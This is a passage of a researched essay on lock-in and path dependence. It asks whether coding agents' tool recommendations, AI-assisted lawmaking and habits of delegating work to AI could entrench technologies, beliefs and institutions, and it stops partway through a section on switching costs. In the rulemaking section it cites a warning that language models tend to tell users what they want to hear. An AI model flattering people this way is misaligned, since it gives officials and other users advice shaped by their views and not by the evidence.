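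Willison separates this from the question of which tools models recommend, where he cites Ong and Vikati's survey as evidence of strong preferences. A manual helps only after someone has decided to use the tool, and someone who doesn't know that an alternative exists can't tell the agent to read about it.

Searching the web could let an agent find new tools without the user's help. In Armature's tests, Codex searched in 94 per cent of sessions, Cursor in 67 per cent and Claude Code in about 30 per cent. But searching doesn't guarantee a wider choice, because Codex usually limited its searches to particular websites. Agents also don't always pick what they find, and none chose PayPal even though it came up in 139 sessions.

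An experimenter could measure both effects by giving agents the same task in three versions. The first would name no tool, the second would name an unfamiliar one, and the third would name the same unfamiliar tool and supply its manual. The first would show which tool the agent favors, and the other two would show how much a user loses by choosing a different one. The two results may be very different for the same product. For example, Prisma has published an official skill that helps agents use it, which is valuable to programmers who have already chosen Prisma, but when Ong and Vikati left the choice to Opus 4.6, it picked Drizzle every time.

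## Has AI advice changed which technologies are adopted?

A coding agent's advice affects a market only if it changes what people adopt. If it does, the effect could outlast the agent, because later models learn from the code those people publish. Vale.Rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* describes how this could hold back a new framework. If the framework appears after a model's training data ends, the model can't help with it, so developers avoid it and publish few examples of its use. The next model then has little to learn from. The opposite would happen with a technology that models favour. More people would adopt it and publish code that uses it, and later models would recommend it more strongly.

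Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step in the loop | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| AI systems recommend A more often than B | Many systems' answers to the same open request |
| The advice leads more people to adopt A | A random change in the advice, followed by a difference in what people use |
| Those people publish more code and text about A | Counts of public projects, traced back to advised adopters |
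| Later models learn from that material | Models trained with and without it |
| Those models recommend A more strongly | Tests of successive models that differ only in their training data |

Surveys of coding agents have established the opening step for some kinds of tool. The evidence for the others is much thinner.

### How strong could the loop be?

Suppose a fraction f of adopters follow a model's advice, the rest split evenly between A and B, and each new model is trained on all the public code so far. If the model recommends A exactly as often as A appears in that code, the urn function, which gives the probability that the next adopter chooses A, is fx + (1 − f)/2, where x is A's share. This equals x only when x is one half, so the feedback from advice to training data slows the decline of an early lead but can't preserve it.

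If the model instead always recommends the more common option, the leader's share settles at 1/2 + f/2, where f is the share of adopters who follow the advice. If 10 per cent follow it, the leader's share is 55 per cent. The loop therefore creates a lasting lead only if models exaggerate popularity, and the lead is large only if there are also many followers or other increasing returns. Ong and Vikati found near-unanimous picks in some categories, which suggests that models do exaggerate popularity, although they did not always pick the most common tool.

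An incumbent also benefits from the code that people wrote before its rival existed. Suppose it has a million public projects, and 60 per cent of the 200,000 new projects each year use the newcomer. The newcomer would then take 25 years to overtake it in total projects. If the total number of projects doubles every year instead, the newcomer overtakes it in the third year. Rapid growth in AI-written code could therefore reduce an incumbent's advantage in training data, provided that the agents writing this code don't simply choose the incumbent.

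### From public code to later advice

AI systems now write a substantial share of public code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) made an early estimate by running a classifier on over 80 million contributions to Python projects. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports the result: AI wrote roughly 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. The code-hosting company GitHub claims a much larger role for agents in 2026. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual Octoverse report, agents started 17 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in March and over 40 per cent in September. These figures don't measure who chose the technology.

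Public discussion of programming has meanwhile fallen sharply. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, count 986 new questions on the help site Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from a peak of about 207,000 in March 2014. The decline began years before ChatGPT and probably hurts new tools most, because models can already learn about older ones from years of public answers.

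There is also direct evidence that old material shapes what models write. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that ten models specified in their code. The versions each model specified most often were 9 to 31 months older than the end of its training data. The lag was longest for the model with the most recent training data, so later data does not automatically bring newer advice. The study did not examine the choice between rival libraries. If that choice has a similar lag, today's adoptions will affect advice only after a year or more, and the market may have changed by then.

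*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) lists biased patterns and degraded training data among the risks of AI-written code. These risks are a reason to measure the feedback loop, but they don't show that the whole loop is already operating.

### GitHub's case that AI changed language choice

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript that lets programmers state what type of data each variable holds, so that software can catch many mistakes before the program runs. In August 2025 it became the language with the most contributors on GitHub. It had 2.63 million, 66 per cent more than a year earlier but only about 42,000 more than Python, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that Python grew by 49 per cent and JavaScript by 25 per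 cent over the same year.

GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes the change partly to a "convenience loop", in which developers remember which technologies worked smoothly with AI and choose them again. Declared types rule out many wrong answers, which makes AI-written code more reliable. This explanation is plausible, but the article doesn't compare developers who used AI with similar developers who didn't.

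GitHub also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the AI assistant Copilot and its parent company, Microsoft, develops TypeScript. GitHub reports that 80 per cent of new developers use Copilot within a week, but *L'IA abaisse les barrières mais amplifie les mauvais patterns* asks whether an ignored suggestion counts as use. GitHub's app builder, Spark, relies on TypeScript, as heise online's *GitHub* points out, so some people may produce TypeScript without choosing it.

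Other explanations fit the same trend:

- **Framework defaults.** Astro, Next.js and Angular set up new projects in TypeScript, as @IT's *LLM生成コンパイルエラーの「型チェック」関連は何％？* (2026) notes. AI may still contribute indirectly, because an agent that chooses Next.js usually gets TypeScript with it.
- **The merits of types.** Types also help people to maintain large programs without AI. @IT cites a finding that 94 per cent of the compile errors in AI-written code involved type checks. This shows what the checks catch, not that models make fewer mistakes in typed languages.
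- **Earlier growth.** The software company JetBrains has surveyed developers since 2017, five years before Copilot's general release. TypeScript's use has more than tripled over that period, according to @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？*, though a comparison of the end points can't show how much of the growth came before AI assistants.

The ranking of programming languages depends on the measure. In 2026 TypeScript had the most contributors on GitHub but was fifth in the JetBrains survey, where Python came first. JavaScript came first in Stack Overflow's survey.

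TypeScript isn't clearly pulling away from Python either. It accounted for about 55 per cent of the two languages' combined growth in the year to August 2025, and 53 per cent in the year to September 2026. Many people use both, so the languages aren't strictly competing, but a strong feedback loop in favour of TypeScript should have raised that share. Rust grew faster than any other leading language in the second year and doubled its contributors, although the older models that Twist and colleagues tested had never chosen it.

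Guido van Rossum, who created Python, expects AI to adapt to people rather than people to AI. 平田 (2026), in *GitHubで人気の言語ランキング「PythonがTypeScriptに抜かれた」ことの意味*, reports his view that models see too little Python with declared types because most tutorials leave the types out. He says models still add them correctly when asked. If he is right, users can ask for types and don't need to change languages.

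### Projects with and without agents

According to the Octoverse report for 2026, TypeScript was the main language in 35 per cent of that year's new repositories (project folders) with signs of agent use and 24 per cent of those without. @IT adds that agents choose from a narrower range of languages when nobody specifies one, and choose TypeScript most often.

The people and projects that use agents seem to have favoured TypeScript already, so the difference of 11 percentage points may not be an effect of agents. Among repositories created before 2026, the figures were 27 and 17 per cent, a difference of 10 points. Many of those projects must have settled on a language before an agent worked on them, although some began with an agent's help.

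In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers before and after their first detectable use of Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of this increase remained when they excluded every change Claude had helped write. They caution that a developer may install an agent because of a new project in an unfamiliar language, so the agent may not be the cause. Both researchers have ties to GitHub.

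The result suggests that agents make it easier to switch languages, but it doesn't rule out the market concentrating on fewer of them. If one developer knows Python, another Java and a third Rust, and all three add TypeScript, each knows more languages than before, but they now have one in common.

### What happened to packages

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, looked for a change in which contributors succeed. They measured a contribution's success by how many other packages came to depend on the project. Contributors who had succeeded once tended to succeed again. About a fifth of this persistence came from a lasting personal advantage, and the rest behaved like fading momentum.

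After ChatGPT's release, the weight of the lasting advantage rose by only 0.03 more than ageing careers would explain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23. This interval is too wide to rule out a moderate change. The estimate also covers contributors rather than packages, so AI could have moved users from one package to another without changing which contributors do well. The data end in September 2025, when agents wrote less code than they do now.

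Other studies have suitable designs but measure different outcomes. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment on developers' code, knowledge sharing and skills. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compared Python and R packages before and after Copilot's release, but its Python sample came from the 2,000 most popular packages, so it can't show what happened to new ones. No published causal study seems to have measured whether AI advice changed the choice between rival libraries, or how libraries released just after a major model's training cutoff fared.

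Popularity itself may affect adoption less than the loop requires. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports that visible signs of popularity (social proof) had no impact on software downloads. It also reports that past downloads by people predict later ones, but a package's quality could explain both.

AI may also change whether people adopt a product at all. Malo and colleagues cite a survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. But purchased software's share of American investment rose, so the effect on the whole market is unclear.

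### Can anyone estimate the following share?

If agent users would otherwise have made the same choice at the 24 per cent rate seen in projects without agents, the 35 per cent rate in projects with agents would imply a following share of about 14 per cent. The same calculation gives 12 per cent for the older repositories, but developers chose the language for many of those without an agent. Most of the 14 per cent could therefore reflect who uses agents rather than what the agents advised.

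Surveys don't show whether AI advice has changed which technologies are adopted. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes answers from more than 30,000 people. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* reports that 70 per cent use AI agents when they first tackle a technical problem, but only 6.6 per cent trust AI with important decisions. Just 2 per cent gave AI features as their reason for recommending a technology. However, someone who lets an agent install a database may not consider that an important decision, or a decision at all.

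The share of users who follow an agent's advice could therefore be close to zero among experts who name their tools and close to one among beginners who accept whatever the agent builds. There isn't enough evidence yet to estimate this share for any whole market. An agent's developer could estimate it by randomly varying the recommended tool in new projects where several would work equally well, then checking which tool each project still used six months later.

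### Stronger incumbents or new winners?

TypeScript, Python and JavaScript all had large followings before coding agents existed. Proof that AI sped up their growth would therefore be evidence that AI advice can reinforce an established technology's lead, but it would not show that early advice can select a winner among new rivals.

Newcomers also seem able to grow without much help from models. Twist and colleagues found that only three of the eight models they tested ever used the web framework FastAPI, in 9 per cent of responses, although it was growing much faster than its established rivals. Models rarely using FastAPI may have slowed its growth but did not stop it. The Python package manager uv was among the ten fastest-growing projects on GitHub in 2025, which GitHub attributes to demand for speed.

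Frameworks for building AI agents are a better place to look for selection because the category is young. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared 51 of them and found that the top five had over 93 per cent of monthly downloads. LangChain had 233 million, more than the next four combined. Early AI advice could have contributed to this concentration, but so could an early start, quality or a well-known owner (two of the top five belong to Anthropic and OpenAI). The download counts also include automated installations.

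Claude Code's shift from Prisma to Drizzle within a few model releases offers a sharper test. If advice changes adoption, new projects by Claude Code users should have moved towards Drizzle soon after those releases, while similar projects by Codex users should have moved less. Ibrahim and Zaki report that GitHub removed commit authors' details from its public data stream in October 2025, so outside researchers may now need GitHub's help to run this test.

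### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop for beliefs. Language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persistent, and is mainly concerned with false beliefs.

The mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, imperfect measurement and combines all their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI in turn learns from the users' estimates. It multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust weight λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's stated confidence by λ₂. A weight of zero means ignoring the other's estimate, and a weight of one means taking its stated confidence at face value.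 Users don't realise that the AI's estimate already includes their own, so they count the same evidence again.

Confidence that passes from the AI to all the users and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

Below the threshold, the repeated evidence loses weight and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. Above it, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while each round of measurements adds only a fixed amount, so early errors never disappear, much as small events persist in an urn model. In 15 simulated runs with a product of 0.9, beliefs moved towards the truth, but with a product of 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

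With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But a popular chatbot need not cause lock-in, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is simply λ₂. Then, however many users there are, lock-in requires them to give the AI's estimate more weight than its stated confidence warrants. The theorem also guarantees only that the final belief will not be exactly right, so the error could be small.

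The researchers next simulated 100 people with the model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion on a question from a debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority", played by the same model, announced a summary of all the opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. They may have converged more readily than real people would.

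The final test used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages by how closely related the concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, the fall was statistically significant on only two of their six measures. Among the most active users, diversity also fell on all six measures, and two of those falls were statistically significant.

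Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell. New versions may have attracted different tasks, for example. A narrower range of concepts in people's messages also doesn't prove that they hold fewer opinions, since they may be asking about fewer subjects.

Even a real loss of diversity in beliefs would not amount to lock-in of a standard. Users stay with a standard because each would lose something by switching alone. Someone who changes their mind about population decline can still work with people who haven't. Conversely, typists can disagree about the best keyboard and all still use QWERTY. A shared belief could help start a standard by persuading early adopters to choose the same option, but incompatibility or switching costs would have to keep them there.

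Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could use the same method to vary which technology the chatbot recommends, then record what people adopt and whether they keep it once the advice changes.

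## Could early AI advice settle practices and institutional designs?

Economists and political scientists use the word "institutions" for the shared rules of countries, professions and companies, including courts, voting systems and pension schemes. The economic historian Douglass North argued in 1990 that institutions have all the sources of increasing returns that Arthur had found in technologies. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) extended the argument to politics.

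A state pension scheme has all four features on Arthur's list. It has set-up costs, because the government must create an agency and keep records on every worker before it can pay anyone. It involves learning, because officials get better at running it, and coordination, because employers and insurers design their own pensions to fit around it. It also depends on adaptive expectations, meaning that people act on what they expect to last. Workers who count on a state pension save less, which gives them a reason to oppose its abolition.

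North thought these effects were strongest where many institutions fit together. People learn whatever skills the existing rules reward, so if the rules reward piracy, they will invest in becoming good pirates. As Pierson recounts, North used this to explain why poorer countries do not simply adopt the institutions of richer ones.

Pierson added a source of increasing returns that Arthur's model lacks. A group that gains political authority can rewrite the rules in its own favour, which makes it more likely to win again. For example, a party with a narrow majority might redraw electoral districts to suit itself. A small early advantage can grow this way until the losing side stops resisting, which an observer may mistake for consent.

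### How a pension scheme becomes harder to replace

Suppose a country is choosing between two designs. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, this year's workers pay this year's pensioners. In a funded scheme, each worker saves for their own retirement. People work for 40 years and draw a pension for 20. Each year of work after the scheme begins earns them £200 a year in retirement, or £4,000 in total. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no interest, inflation or population growth. The pay-as-you-go scheme then develops as follows:

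| Years since the scheme began | What each worker pays that year | Pensions promised but not yet paid, per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £4,000 |
| 10 | £225 | £39,000 |
| 30 | £1,950 | £98,000 |
| 60 | £4,000 | £120,000 |

A funded scheme would cost each worker £4,000 a year from the start. Pay-as-you-go is much cheaper for decades because the early pensioners have earned only small pensions, so a government thinking about the next election has a strong reason to choose it. Replacing it would mean honouring promises worth £4,000 per worker after one year and £120,000 after 60 years. In the first year of a new funded scheme, each worker would have to pay £4,000 for existing pensioners and save another £4,000 for themselves.

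Social Security, the American state pension, is largely pay-as-you-go. Pierson recounts that in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to tackle its long-term finances because he didn't want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

The example shows only that pay-as-you-go becomes expensive to leave, so it may still be the better design. The cost of reform rises even though the number of workers stays the same, because promises accumulate. It would rise even if no other country had chosen the same scheme.

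### Which parts of the adoption models survive?

Arthur's model has many adopters, each making a small choice. A country usually chooses one pension scheme after a long argument, so there is no adoption lead to measure. The random walk fits better when many states, cities or companies choose separately and can copy one another, but consistent advice has less of an advantage over chance when there are few of them. Among 50 legislatures, if 10 per cent follow the advice, the recommended option gets an average lead of only five, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about seven. With thousands of firms, the lead from consistent advice would soon exceed the gap produced by chance.

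Many institutional choices also need the consent of several bodies, any of which can veto them. Suppose a new rule needs approval from four bodies that decide independently, and each would approve it 70 per cent of the time. The rule then passes 24 per cent of the time. If one body is advised to approve the rule, follows that advice a third of the time and otherwise decides as before, its chance of approving rises to 80 per cent, but the rule's chance of passing rises only to 27 per cent. If all four bodies do the same, the rule passes 41 per cent of the time. Consistent advice still matters, because every body that could block the rule has to approve it.

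If repeal needs the same four approvals, the rule may last only because its opponents can't obtain them. Pierson notes that politicians often create such obstacles on purpose, to bind their successors or to make their own promises believable. A rule can therefore last without becoming more valuable through use, so its age alone is not evidence of increasing returns.

Power can also matter more than the number of adopters. Pierson illustrates path dependence with the Pólya urn. The urn can represent a power struggle if each ball stands for a unit of influence and the winner of each dispute gains one more. But the weaker side keeps winning some disputes in this model, and one side can shut the other out only if feedback is stronger than proportional. Pierson acknowledges in a footnote that models with only two possible outcomes are probably closer to many real cases.

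A government can end some lock-ins that individuals can't by ordering everyone to change at the same time. Pierson cites Britain's adoption of metric units, though he stresses that the switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to change together. A government replacing a pay-as-you-go pension would still have to pay for the transition.

Markets are less help in correcting a bad institution than a bad technical standard. Liebowitz and Margolis expect somebody to profit from replacing an inferior standard, but Pierson replies that nobody can patent a key economic institution or raise venture capital to build one. Voters also find it hard to work out which rule caused a bad result. Pierson concludes that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse.

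### Institutions that change gradually

Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and other political scientists object that accounts like this make institutions look too rigid. Reformers who can't abolish a rule may add a new one beside it, which these scholars call layering. For example, a government might encourage private saving alongside a pay-as-you-go pension. Reformers may also use an institution for a new purpose (conversion), or leave a rule alone while conditions change (drift). If the pension age stays at 60 while people live longer, the scheme becomes more expensive although nobody has changed the law.

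The economic historian Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin have argued that an institution can also weaken its own support. In that case, feedback that was initially positive becomes negative, and an early lead does not protect the institution.

The survival of an organisation is weak evidence that its original design survived. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when Pierson wrote. That persistence is impressive, but a surviving association may have very different aims from those of its founders.

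Gradual change is a more serious problem for the adoption models than the small number of choices, because their options are fixed. A country that founds pension scheme A may have something much closer to B forty years later. Early advice could then determine which scheme the country founds without determining how it works by that point.

### AI in the drafting of laws and rules

AI advice can settle an institutional design only if officials use it, if it changes the design they choose, and if that design lasts. There is now good evidence that officials use AI. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial AI-text detector on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, most of them government bodies. It flagged almost nothing from 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. At China's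 internet regulator, the detector attributed an average of 13 per cent of each document to AI. It found no sign of AI in the two American sources closest to AI policymaking. The detector's maker helped fund the study, and Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that such tools can be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built their own detector instead and trained it on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of the same texts. They found that undisclosed AI writing rose steadily from 2022 in British written statements and Swedish motions (proposals by members). The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* mentions another analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature.

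A detector can recognise AI's wording, but it can't show whether AI suggested the policy or only tidied the sentences. Many of the uses governments describe are closer to clerical work. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and that New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on explanatory notes.

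The New Indian Express article *Lawmaking can't be left to AI* describes a system in the United Arab Emirates meant to draft laws and predict when they need to change. It warns that later models that learn from AI-written laws may repeat the errors in them, much as they could with AI-written code.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a then unpublished aviation rule. In a demonstration, however, Gemini's draft appeared to leave out the text of the regulation, the part that would show a choice of design.

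The closest thing to evidence of influence comes from Kazakhstan. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* describes a bill on children's online safety that members of parliament drafted with their own AI platform. The deputy speaker said the platform had helped develop the bill's measures, including parental controls. But the head of parliament's AI laboratory said AI doesn't determine the content of policy and that members had reviewed and refined all its proposals. Parental controls are also a familiar idea that the drafters might well have included without AI. The bill still had to go to the government for review, so it can't show whether an AI-influenced design lasts.

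The other examples show only that officials used AI or planned to. None shows that a government chose a different design because of AI advice, or that such a design lasted.

It is also unclear how consistent the advice would be. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model says about it. This could lead officials in different places towards the same familiar designs. But Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. If officials on opposite sides each get support for their initial views, the advice will largely cancel out.

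Advice is more likely to be consistent if a government requires all its agencies to use the same tool. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Virginia's governor did this in 2025, as part of an effort to cut the state's regulation by a third. A researcher could test the tool's influence by comparing the rules that Virginia's agencies cut with those cut by similar agencies in states that set the same target without using the tool.

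Influence could also spread between countries. The Kazakh platform drew on international practice as well as Kazakh law. If many governments' tools do the same, the first few laws on a new subject could become the model for the rest. The adoption models would fit this case fairly well, since each country that copied a law would make it more prominent for the next country.

### Delegating work to AI and checking the result

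Working practices are closer to Arthur's model than constitutions are, because many people choose them separately. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how much work people hand to AI and how carefully they check the result. The people in the model have incomplete information and settle for a method that seems good enough. These methods range from accepting a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves to accepting whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious.

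People who delegate tasks to an AI may change their method after each task, depending on how much they trust the AI, how noticeable its errors were and how much effort checking took. Errors they don't notice give them no reason to change, so a system that sounds fluent and confident can keep people delegating even when it is often wrong.

Hila describes three possible outcomes for a whole population:

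- **Delegation lock-in.** Careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with people who don't check.
- **Stratified assurance.** A lasting minority continues to check.
- **High-integrity provenance.** Organisations set rules for using AI, such as requirements to disclose its use and show where information came from.

For delegation lock-in, Hila adapts Arthur's formula. The value of delegating when n people do it is

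U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n,

where P(n) is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from each person who works the same way. Quality eventually falls as n grows, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

This formula does not always produce path dependence. Imagine a profession of 100 people in which delegating takes one unit of effort and gives a quality of 80, minus 0.4 for each person who delegates. Checking takes two units and always gives a quality of 90, and people who check also gain r from each person who does the same. The outcome then depends on r:

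| Gain r | Value to each person if all check | Value to each person if all delegate | Better choice for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65 | 60 | Delegating, whatever the others do |
| 0.5 | 95 | 90 | Checking if fewer than 25 people delegate, and delegating if more do |

In both cases, everyone would be better off if they all checked. When r is 0.2, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the whole group worse off. Hila presents delegation lock-in as a problem of this kind. But the prisoner's dilemma here has only one stable outcome, so people end up delegating wherever they start, regardless of early advice. When r is 0.5, there are two stable outcomes, and an adviser who persuaded slightly more than 25 people to delegate could lead the whole profession to delegate.

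Hila treats disclosing AI use in small groups as a separate problem, in which people do best by matching what others do. This problem also has two stable outcomes, so early guidance from a professional body could decide whether its members disclose their AI use.

The model is theoretical, but two recent cases show how long checking can take. Stokel-Walker reports that a British government tool took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes, and that experts then spent 22 hours, 11 times as long, checking its work. That is still only about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response closely. In the European Parliament, legal experts needed two days to show that one piece of AI legal advice was wrong, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

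British members of parliament do not seem to have settled on one way of using AI for speeches. The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had drafted one in ten of the words spoken in debates. More than half of members barely used it, but the heaviest user had it write three quarters of his contributions. This looks more like Hila's mixed population than delegation lock-in, although an AI detector can't show whether a member checked the text. Many of the heavy users first entered parliament in 2024, so heavy use may spread as longer-serving members leave.

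When The Economist contacted the heaviest users, most responded with surprise or denial, which suggests that disclosure is not yet the norm. Since 2024, the European Parliament has required its staff to disclose their use of AI, but the requirement does not cover members' speeches and amendments. Covering those too may mean changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which members would have to approve.

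## When can early lock-in be prevented or undone?

A government or company can most easily influence a standard while few people have adopted any of the options, because a small push can then put one ahead. But at that stage nobody has used the options long enough to know which is best. By the time people know, the leader may be too far ahead to catch. David described this problem in 1987. He called the short period in which a modest intervention can still work a narrow policy window, and the authorities who must act during it "blind giants". Puffert notes that David found path dependence interesting partly because a market can lock in before anyone knows how much benefit each path will bring.

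David advised "blind giants", authorities that don't know which option is best, to stop any option from becoming entrenched too soon, though this makes everyone wait longer for a common standard. Arthur's advice to tilt the market towards one option at the outset was meant for governments that already have a clear favourite.

The earlier example with dollar values shows how much a late start can cost. R-agents begin by valuing A at $10 more than B, and each adoption adds $1 to a technology's value. Suppose a government favours B and acts before anyone has adopted either. It can pay the first adopter $10 to choose B, the second $9, and so on down to $1 for the tenth. B then needs no more subsidy, and the government has spent $55. If it waits until A is 130 adopters ahead, R-agents value A at $140 more than B. The payments must start at $140 and fall by $1 with each adoption, for a total of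 $9,870, about 180 times as much.

A smaller late subsidy may have no effect. When A is 130 ahead, S-agents value it at $100 more than B, so every newcomer still chooses A if the subsidy for B is below $100. If the subsidy is above $140, every newcomer chooses B, and A eventually disappears. Only a subsidy between these amounts reopens competition, with some newcomers choosing A and others B. Arthur therefore thought a government would struggle to keep road and rail in balance by subsidising whichever had fallen behind.

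The early $55 would work just as well if the government had picked the wrong technology. Arthur considered two ways to learn more about neglected options before it is too late, and found problems with both. The law could entitle people who try an immature technology to compensation from later users. But if the right covers only one version, later users can easily get round it, and if it covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, it discourages others from exploring. A government could instead pay people to adopt less popular options, but it may struggle to tell which of them will ever repay the money, and exploring many unknown paths is itself expensive.

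### Ways out of an established standard

A good enough rival can displace the leader without help. In the example, B would have to improve by more than $140 to attract every newcomer when A is 130 ahead. Something similar happened in the early twentieth century with motor ships, which used much less fuel than steamers. Shipowners got this saving whatever engines other owners used, so motor ships had no large network to overcome.

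When equipment wears out, its owner can choose freely what to replace it with only if the new equipment doesn't have to match anything else. Ships wear out one at a time, for example, and an owner can replace an old steamer with a motor ship. But Britain's small coal wagons were worth replacing only in large numbers, and they survived until nationalisation after the Second World War.

Lock-in sometimes ends because the leading option stops working. Puffert describes a 1996 study by Cowan and Gunby of farmers who choose between chemical pesticides and integrated pest management, which relies partly on predatory insects to eat the harmful ones. Pesticide drifting in from neighbouring fields often makes integrated pest management impossible, so a farmer can rarely switch alone. New or pesticide-resistant pests have sometimes broken this local lock-in. Nobody can plan such a shock, but people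 who have maintained an alternative are better able to take advantage of one.

A sponsor can overcome a rival's early lead by giving up some profit. JVC shared VHS with competitors instead of remaining its only seller, and in the late 1970s VHS overtook Betamax despite Sony's head start. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, observes that a sponsor can lose control of its network even when that network wins. Sponsors may also attract customers with low initial prices, but Greenstein points out that these benefit new users and not necessarily people who already own equipment.

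When people need to use the same standard, they may have to switch together. Britain's Great Western Railway used a broad gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. In North America, independent railways cooperated to establish a continental standard once demand for long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has a different gauge from France, and the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has deterred it from changing. The cost of a coordinated switch therefore depends heavily on how much people have built before they agree to switch.

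Puffert found that wherever a region has resolved its differences in gauge, one of the earliest gauges has become the standard. In Britain, the Great Western gave up its broad gauge for Stephenson's narrower one, although engineers have usually favoured a gauge broader than Stephenson's. Coordination ended the incompatibility there, but it entrenched an early choice instead of reversing it.

Wanting what is best for everyone may not be enough to get people to switch together. In Holehouse and Pollitt's model, people who try to do what is best for everyone are more likely to stay stuck on the worse option for long periods than people who consider only themselves. This is probably because switching alone makes the old standard less useful to those who stay, and altruists take that loss into account.

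Adapters let people change systems at different times. In the late nineteenth century, alternating current began to displace direct current in electricity supply. According to a study by David and Bunn, cited by Greenstein, converters between the two helped determine how this happened. With a converter, an electricity company could generate alternating current and still supply customers whose motors ran on direct current.

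A dominant firm may resist adapters because they make it easier for its customers to leave. It also gains less from reaching a small rival's customers than the rival gains from reaching the dominant firm's. Greenstein suggests that IBM's role in blocking a common standard for representing text on mainframe computers may be an example.

Adapters can also make a switch practical when it looks too expensive. When Greenstein wrote, many observers thought that Americans owned too many colour televisions to abandon the existing broadcasting standard. They wanted high-definition television to work with those sets, even if this meant a poorer picture. The United States instead adopted an incompatible digital standard, and its full-power stations ended analogue broadcasting in June 2009. Viewers could keep using their old sets by adding a converter box.

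### Does AI make it easier to leave?

Switching costs are one of the main barriers to leaving a standard, and AI systems can now do some of the work of switching. The best-documented example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate the whole program from one programming language to another in 11 days in May 2026.

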